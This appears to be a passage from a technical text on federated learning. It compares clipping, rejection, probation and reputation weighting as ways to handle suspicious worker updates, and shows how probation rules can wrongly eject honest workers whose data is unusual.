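Clipping usually preserves more of the contribution of a worker with unusual data than rejection does. Suppose the limit is 1.5 times the length of the trusted update, and an honest worker sends an update 2.07 times as long as the trusted one, the largest ratio in the calibration data. Rejection discards this update, while clipping shortens it to 72% of its length and keeps its direction. Clipping the worker's updates every round still biases the model away from its data, but less than rejecting them does.

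Probation separates the decision about one update from the decision about the worker. In ARGUS, a neighbour moves from "trusted" to "suspected" after several rejections in a row. Further rejections lead to permanent ejection; otherwise, the neighbour becomes trusted again. The published probabilities match a rule that ejects a neighbour after two consecutive rejections and at least one more in the next three rounds.

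Such a rule works very well if false alarms are rare and random. ARGUS rejected an honest neighbour's update 1.1% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. Biswas and colleagues calculate that a worker has at most a 0.02% chance of ejecting a given honest neighbour within 50 rounds, or less than 1% allowing for some correlation between rounds.

But the calculation gives every honest worker the same rejection rate. The next table applies the rule to the atypical oilfield sites as well, treating rounds as independent.

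| Worker | Rejected per round | Chance that a sequence leading to ejection starts in a given round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest worker in ARGUS | 1.1% | 0.0004% |
| Atypical site, θ = 2.5 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Atypical site, θ = 1.5 | 66% | 42% |
| Attacker in ARGUS | 80% | 63% |

At θ = 1.5, an atypical honest site looks almost the same as an attacker, and probation would soon turn its frequent rejections into permanent exclusion. Counting violations protects workers that are occasionally rejected by chance, but it cannot correct a test that is biased against a worker's data. The operator therefore needs evidence other than repeated failures of the same distance test before ejecting a worker, such as the neighbours' confirmation in ARGUS.

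An operator can also accept every update but give suspicious workers less weight. Shrestha and Joshi tested this using scores based on each worker's current and past behaviour. On very uneven data, final accuracy was 96.4% with weighting alone and 95.3% when the server also screened out updates. Results varied by about 1.5 points between the five runs, so the difference is uncertain. Weighting alone kept the contributions of unusual honest workers, but it let every malicious update into the average. Shrestha and Joshi suggest quarantine or probation as a compromise, but have not tested either.
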